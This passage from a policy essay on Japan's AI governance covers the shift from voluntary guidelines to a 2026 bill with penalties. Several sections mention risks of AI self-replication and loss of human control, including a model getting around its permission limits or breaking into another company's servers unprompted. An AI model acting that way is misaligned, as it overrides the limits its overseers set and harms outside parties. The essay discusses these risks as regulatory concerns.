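Defenders of soft law argue that it can keep pace with the technology. The interim report shows how detailed rules can become outdated. The EU places extra duties on general-purpose models trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> computing operations, but developers have also built strong models at a smaller scale, so the experts questioned whether size was the right test. Ministries can replace such a test in the next version of a guideline, which is usually faster than changing a statute.

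The record since 2024 supports this only in part. The ministries revised the Guidelines three times in two years, but they took a year to go from mentioning agents in a footnote to defining them, and they postponed fuller treatment of multi-agent systems. The AI Promotion Act took about ten months from the study group's first meeting to passage, so a law with few duties can evidently be made as quickly as a guideline. The EU's much more detailed law took over three years from proposal to entry into force.

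Innovation is the council's other main argument. It believed that Japanese companies take compliance so seriously that new rules could make them more hesitant than necessary about research and new services. It also worried about slow adoption. In a survey it cited, 46.8% of Japanese companies used generative AI at work, compared with 84.7% in the United States and 72.7% in Germany. But Japan had no law specifically on AI at the time, so one cannot explain the low figure. Some of the council's evidence suggests that rules could increase use. Among 620 people who were undecided or reluctant about using generative AI, 22% said they would want to use it if proper monitoring and auditing existed, and about as many wanted regulation of privacy and data leaks.

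There is also a case for cooperation, because the state depends on companies to explain what their systems do, and they may be more open if an honest report cannot lead to a fine. This works best with companies that have little to hide, because a company that expects an investigation to embarrass it has good reason to say as little as possible. The AI Promotion Act sets no penalty for doing so.

Critics of soft law can point to public opinion. In a KPMG survey of 17 countries cited in the interim report, only 13% of Japanese respondents thought existing rules and laws made AI safe to use, the lowest share of any country surveyed. About 77% thought AI needed regulation. The council responded that regulation should be reserved for problems that voluntary efforts could not be expected to solve. This is sensible, but officials may not learn which problems those are until someone has been harmed.

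The Guidelines also offer no remedy to the people harmed. MIC and METI call it desirable for companies to respond to people disadvantaged by an AI's judgement, but nobody can force them to. Victims can sue under existing law if they have the evidence, but the company usually holds it. Japan's 2026 code on disclosing training data does not solve this problem because it is also non-binding. An artist who suspects that a developer trained a model on their pictures still depends on the developer choosing to say so. A defender of the Guidelines could reply that the ministries ask companies to keep records. If a company has kept them, a court can order it to hand them over, which makes the victim's case much easier to prove.

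Soft law is weakest against foreign companies. The council relied on the diligence of Japanese companies, and it recognised that distance makes foreign ones harder to hold to the rules. It suggested that officials approach them through a Japanese branch or representative. Some do cooperate. IBM and Amazon Web Services, which need the trust of business customers in Japan, both contributed accounts of their AI governance to the version 1.2 appendix. A developer with no office in Japan, whose model people there use online, has much less to lose by ignoring the government's advice, and neither the Guidelines nor the 2025 Act provides a penalty for doing so.

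## Advanced AI: what the guidelines cover and the move towards binding law (2023–2026)

The AI Guidelines for Business include separate advice for companies involved with advanced AI systems. MIC and METI define these as the most advanced systems, including cutting-edge foundation models (large models that developers can adapt to many tasks). The definition sets no numerical threshold for size or ability, so each company has to decide whether its system counts.

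### The Hiroshima AI Process

This advice comes from the Hiroshima AI Process, which the G7 began after its leaders met in Hiroshima in May 2023, during Japan's presidency. Its purpose was to study international rules for generative AI. That December the G7 completed a policy framework that includes guiding principles and a more detailed code of conduct for developers. The code lists eleven actions, and five of them deal most directly with danger:

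- Identify, evaluate and reduce risks before release and throughout a system's use, including by having testers attack it.
- After release, look for weaknesses, incidents and misuse.
- Publish reports on what the system can and cannot do and on its suitable uses.
- Share information about incidents with other companies, governments and researchers.
- Protect the system, including the numerical weights that make up the model, from thieves and disloyal staff.

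The other six cover risk-management policies, marking AI-generated content, safety research, using AI for global problems, technical standards, and protecting personal data and intellectual property.

Since February 2025, developers have been able to report how they follow the code, and the OECD publishes their answers. According to MIC and METI, 25 organisations had reported by March 2026, nine of them Japanese companies. These reports are useful for comparing companies, but they are voluntary and each is the company's own account.

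### Which severe risks the Guidelines cover

The G7's Hiroshima code lists several risks that the Social Principles left out. It is the main source of the Guidelines' advice on such risks, though the general safety principle and the appendix also briefly discuss human control.

| Subject | Is it named? | Is an action attached? |
|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical weapons | Yes, in the code, with radiological and nuclear weapons | Yes: assess whether the system makes weapons easier to develop or obtain, and reduce the risk |
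| Large cyberattacks | Yes, in the code, as "offensive cyber capabilities" | Yes: assess whether the system can find or exploit software weaknesses, and reduce the risk |
| Self-replication | Yes, in the code, with models that train other models | Yes: assess and reduce the risk |
| Loss of human control | Not by that name in the code; the safety principle and the appendix cover parts of it | Yes: monitor the system, keep it controllable "as necessary" and limit an agent's permissions |
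| Capability thresholds | Not in the code | No |
| Halting development | Only through a general statement in the code against developing AI in ways that pose substantial risks to safety | No test or procedure |

The most serious gap is in the last two rows. A capability threshold is a level of ability, fixed in advance, at which a developer must add safeguards or stop. Suppose a developer's tests show that its new model gives a novice real help in making a pathogen. Under the code, the developer should reduce that risk, but the G7 did not specify how much help is too much or what the developer should do if its safeguards fail. If two companies got the same result, one could release its model and the other cancel it, and both could claim to have followed the code.

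The appendix's advice on loss of control suits an agent that makes mistakes. Limited permissions stop a booking agent from emptying a bank account by mistake, but they offer less protection against a model capable enough to get around them.

### The review of the risk list

The ministries are revising their general list of AI risks, which takes up ten pages of the version 1.2 appendix. In August 2026 they set up a nine-person working group for this, chaired by Hiroshi Nakagawa, who had warned the 2018 council about flash crashes. The current list has more than twenty headings, according to *AIリスク見直しのWG、3回の会合で分類案へ 事務局資料は3回とも非公開* (2026) from the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞. The headings include attacks that corrupt training data, plausible but false answers, overreliance on AI, disinformation, harm to democracy and energy use.

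In version 1.2, the ministries added risks from AI agents and physical AI, such as actions that no human intended and mechanisms too complex to control easily. MIC acknowledges in its papers that the advice on these risks is basic and that the ministries simply attached it to older text.

The group met three times between August and October and moved from listing risks to classifying them. Officials withheld the papers for all three meetings, and the published summaries do not include what members said, so outsiders cannot tell whether the group plans to add biological weapons or self-replication. 日本時事新聞 urged officials to release at least an outline so that companies could prepare.

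The ministries plan to publish the update in late March 2027. Their draft countermeasures include stopping agents that behave abnormally, with separate advice for developers, providers and users. Companies would then have guidance on when to stop a running agent, which is a separate question from when to stop developing a new model.

### Early proposals for a law

Japanese politicians proposed binding rules for the largest developers before the Guidelines for Business were issued. In February 2024, members of a working group in the ruling Liberal Democratic Party published an outline of a "Basic Law for the Promotion of Responsible AI". Under the outline, the state would have designated developers of foundation models above a certain scale and required them to test high-risk systems, share risk information with the government, protect unreleased model weights and publish their models' abilities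 and limits.

The politicians left the detailed standards to industry, much as in agile governance, but they also wanted the state to be able to inspect developers, order improvements and impose financial penalties. The duties they proposed closely resembled the actions in the Hiroshima code, so the proposal would have made parts of a voluntary text legally binding.

The government's AI Strategy Team took up the question that May in *「AI制度に関する考え方」について* (2024). One section covered developers of high-impact, high-risk AI. Other sections covered AI that people were likely to misuse and when hard law should apply.

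Japan enacted the AI Promotion Act in 2025, without penalties. The council and study group that had recommended the law (AI戦略会議・AI制度研究会) wrote in the overview of their interim report that the government should keep examining the legal framework to deal with future risks. Japan's Cabinet Office also lists among the Act's provisions a review clause that requires the government to take any measures that prove necessary.

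### Claude Mythos and the AI Safety Institute

The government adopted its first AI Basic Plan, the policy programme that the Act requires, in December 2025. About six months later, it published a draft revision because the technology had advanced so quickly. According to Japan Herald's *Japan to enhance global cooperation on AI risks*, relaying the news agency Jiji Press, officials were thinking of advanced models such as Claude Mythos, from the American company Anthropic. The government highlighted the growing risk of cyberattacks that exploit AI in the draft, and proposed closer cooperation with foreign agencies and AI developers.

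Cooperation of this kind depends partly on Japan's AI Safety Institute (AISI), which the government set up in February 2024 within the Information-technology Promotion Agency. AISI evaluates the safety of AI models, publishes advice on testing, and helps MIC and METI run the group revising the risk list. It is a technical body, not a regulator, so it relies on developers' willingness to work with it.

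### The 2026 working group

In October 2026 the Cabinet Office set up a working group to review the legal framework, including the AI Promotion Act. George Shishido of the University of Tokyo chairs the seven-member group, which includes practising lawyers, an AI researcher, the head of the AI company ABEJA and a representative of Keidanren. Akihisa Shiozaki, a state minister at the Cabinet Office, opened the first meeting on 28 October. He had been a leading member of the ruling party's AI project team when its working group drafted the 2024 proposal.

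Working group members found that Article 16, which lets the state investigate and advise, worked in some cases but not in others. 日本時事新聞's *AI法見直し、高性能AIに安全確保の義務と罰則付き命令を検討 政府の作業部会が素案* (2026) reports two gaps they identified. Article 16 covers cases in which someone's rights have already been harmed, so it was unclear whether officials could demand a report when they only feared harm. Industry-specific laws apply close to the point of use, which leaves model development and testing without rules.

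A third problem emerged in November, when the working group's papers recorded that some companies had not cooperated with investigations under Article 16, although the Act requires them to. The papers did not name the companies or the investigations, so these cases may have been unrelated to severe risks. They are still the most direct evidence that companies may not comply with a duty that carries no penalty.

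### The four-cell grid

The secretariat used a grid to decide where hard law was needed. It divided AI into systems above a certain level of performance and all others, and divided risks into specified risks and all others. This gives four cells:

| | Specified risks | Other risks |
|---|---|---|
| High-performance AI | Hard law on AI is needed | Existing laws and guidelines |
| Other AI | Existing laws and guidelines | Existing laws and guidelines |

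For example, the new law would cover the provider of a powerful model that could help terrorists make a biological weapon. It would not cover biased scoring of job applicants by the same model, because bias is not one of the specified risks. Labour law and the Guidelines for Business would still apply to that.

The grid limits the law's scope, which addresses several of the members' concerns. Some argued that an AI law should not cover every risk involving AI, particularly where privacy or industry law already applies. Others feared that companies would become too cautious if they could not tell whether the law covered them.

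The boundary between the rows is the weak point. As the 2025 interim report noted, developers can build strong models at a smaller scale, so a threshold based on size could miss dangerous systems.

### Compute or capability

The working group looked at how other governments set this threshold. California and some other American states set it at 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations, ten times the EU's figure. One member expected the amount of computation to fall and argued that Japan also needed to measure what models can do.

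A developer can estimate computation before training, and so know by then whether the law will apply. Capability is more closely tied to the danger, but someone has to test for it, and testers may miss some of a model's abilities. A law could use computation to decide which models need testing and the test results to decide which duties apply. The working group has not yet chosen a computation threshold or a capability test.

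### Duties and penalties

On 11 November, the secretariat proposed legally requiring companies above the performance threshold to take safety measures against the specified risks and report to the state. The state would be able to recommend improvements and, if necessary, issue orders backed by penalties.

The working group's outline of 18 November would require providers to report serious harm when it occurred, and would separately allow the state to demand information. It also proposed a larger role for AISI, without specifying what that role would be.

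The working group also considered it inappropriate to regulate the development or use of AI as such, and it ruled out "direct" penalties for what a company does or fails to do in developing or using AI. According to 日本時事新聞's *AI法見直しの骨子案、罰則は報告や命令に従わない場合に限る* (2026), a company that neglected its safety measures would be punished only if it then refused to report or disobeyed a government order.

This is fair to companies while the safety duties are still vague, because officials must first tell a company what is wrong. It suits sudden disasters less well. If a model helps someone attack a power grid, a recommendation the following week comes too late, and a company that then cooperates fully may escape any penalty under this law. Members had asked at the first meeting whether threats to public safety called for emergency orders and direct penalties. The November outline rejected direct penalties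 and did not list emergency orders as a separate power.

### Foreign companies and the companies' own views

The law would apply to foreign services if people in Japan used them to a certain extent. Members had warned that a law the state could not enforce abroad would burden only Japanese companies. SB Intuitions, a Japanese developer of language models, made the same argument when the working group heard from six companies on 11 November. Companies that only build another provider's AI into their products would probably have lighter duties, since the original provider is better placed to make the model safe.

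The working group chose to regulate providers of AI services, which leaves some cases uncertain. A model still being tested abroad has no users in Japan and would apparently fall outside the law, even though it could cause harm before release. Models with public weights are another difficulty, because anyone can run a copy and, as members noted, the original developer may be unknown.

The companies disagreed about how much law Japan needed. Anthropic's Japanese subsidiary told the working group that voluntary efforts by developers were not enough. It supported binding rules for developers of the most advanced models, including reports on serious incidents and a risk report every six months. It also wanted countries to accept one another's model evaluations and proposed that reports under the Hiroshima AI Process count towards the legal duty.

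Google advised against rigid rules and any requirements that companies would have to meet before releasing a model. It wanted incident reports limited to cases such as those that had caused serious harm in Japan. That would reduce paperwork, but officials would not receive reports of near misses, which they could learn from before anyone was hurt. The working group wanted to collect information when serious harm had occurred or might occur, but it also promised to protect trade secrets, avoid duplicate procedures and keep the rules compatible with those of other countries.

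### The bill outline and loss of control

On 27 November 2026 the government's AI strategy panel presented the outline of a bill to amend the AI Promotion Act. Press reports described its scope differently. Jiji Press's *Japan to Revise AI Law to Introduce Penalties* (2026) mentions only a duty on providers of advanced AI to take measures against cyberattacks. The Chinese technology site IT Home, relaying the Japanese news agency Kyodo in *日本拟修改人工智能法* (2026), reports that providers would have to make their AI refuse questions about how to carry out cyberattacks or make biological weapons. They would also have to prevent it from going beyond its limits, for example by breaking into another company's servers when nobody intended it to.

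The working group's outline of 18 November supports the broader reading. According to 日本時事新聞, the group wanted to cover AI that causes serious disruption, either because people misuse it for cyberattacks or terrorism or because it behaves unexpectedly. The proposal therefore covers loss of control as well as misuse.

"Unexpected" behaviour includes both ordinary malfunctions and a system pursuing an aim nobody gave it. This breadth could make the law easier to enforce, because officials would not have to prove what a model was trying to do. It would also partly fill the one empty row in the government's 2025 table of risks and laws, on humans losing control of general AI. But preventing such behaviour is harder than making a model refuse a question, and a legal duty does not provide the technology to do it. Kuniyoshi told the 2018 council that existing technology could not make AI controllable.

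The size of the penalties is uncertain. Faisal (2026), in *Japan Gives Its AI Law Teeth*, reports on-site inspections, fines of up to 100 million yen (about $628,000) for businesses that disobey orders, and up to a year in prison for individuals. Jiji's report gives no amounts, and the working group had not set any nine days earlier. If Faisal's figures are right, the maximum fine would be lower than California's $1 million and far below the EU's, which is up to €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide turnover. A large developer could easily afford it, so the threat of inspection or prison might matter more.

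The government intends to finalise the bill soon and submit it to the Diet, Japan's parliament, but has not announced a date. An earlier Kyodo report, relayed in IT Home's *日本政府考虑对前沿AI失控行为设立处罚措施* (2026), said the full plan for reforming the system was due by the end of the year. Officials still have to decide how capable a model must be, and how many users in Japan it must have, for the law to apply.
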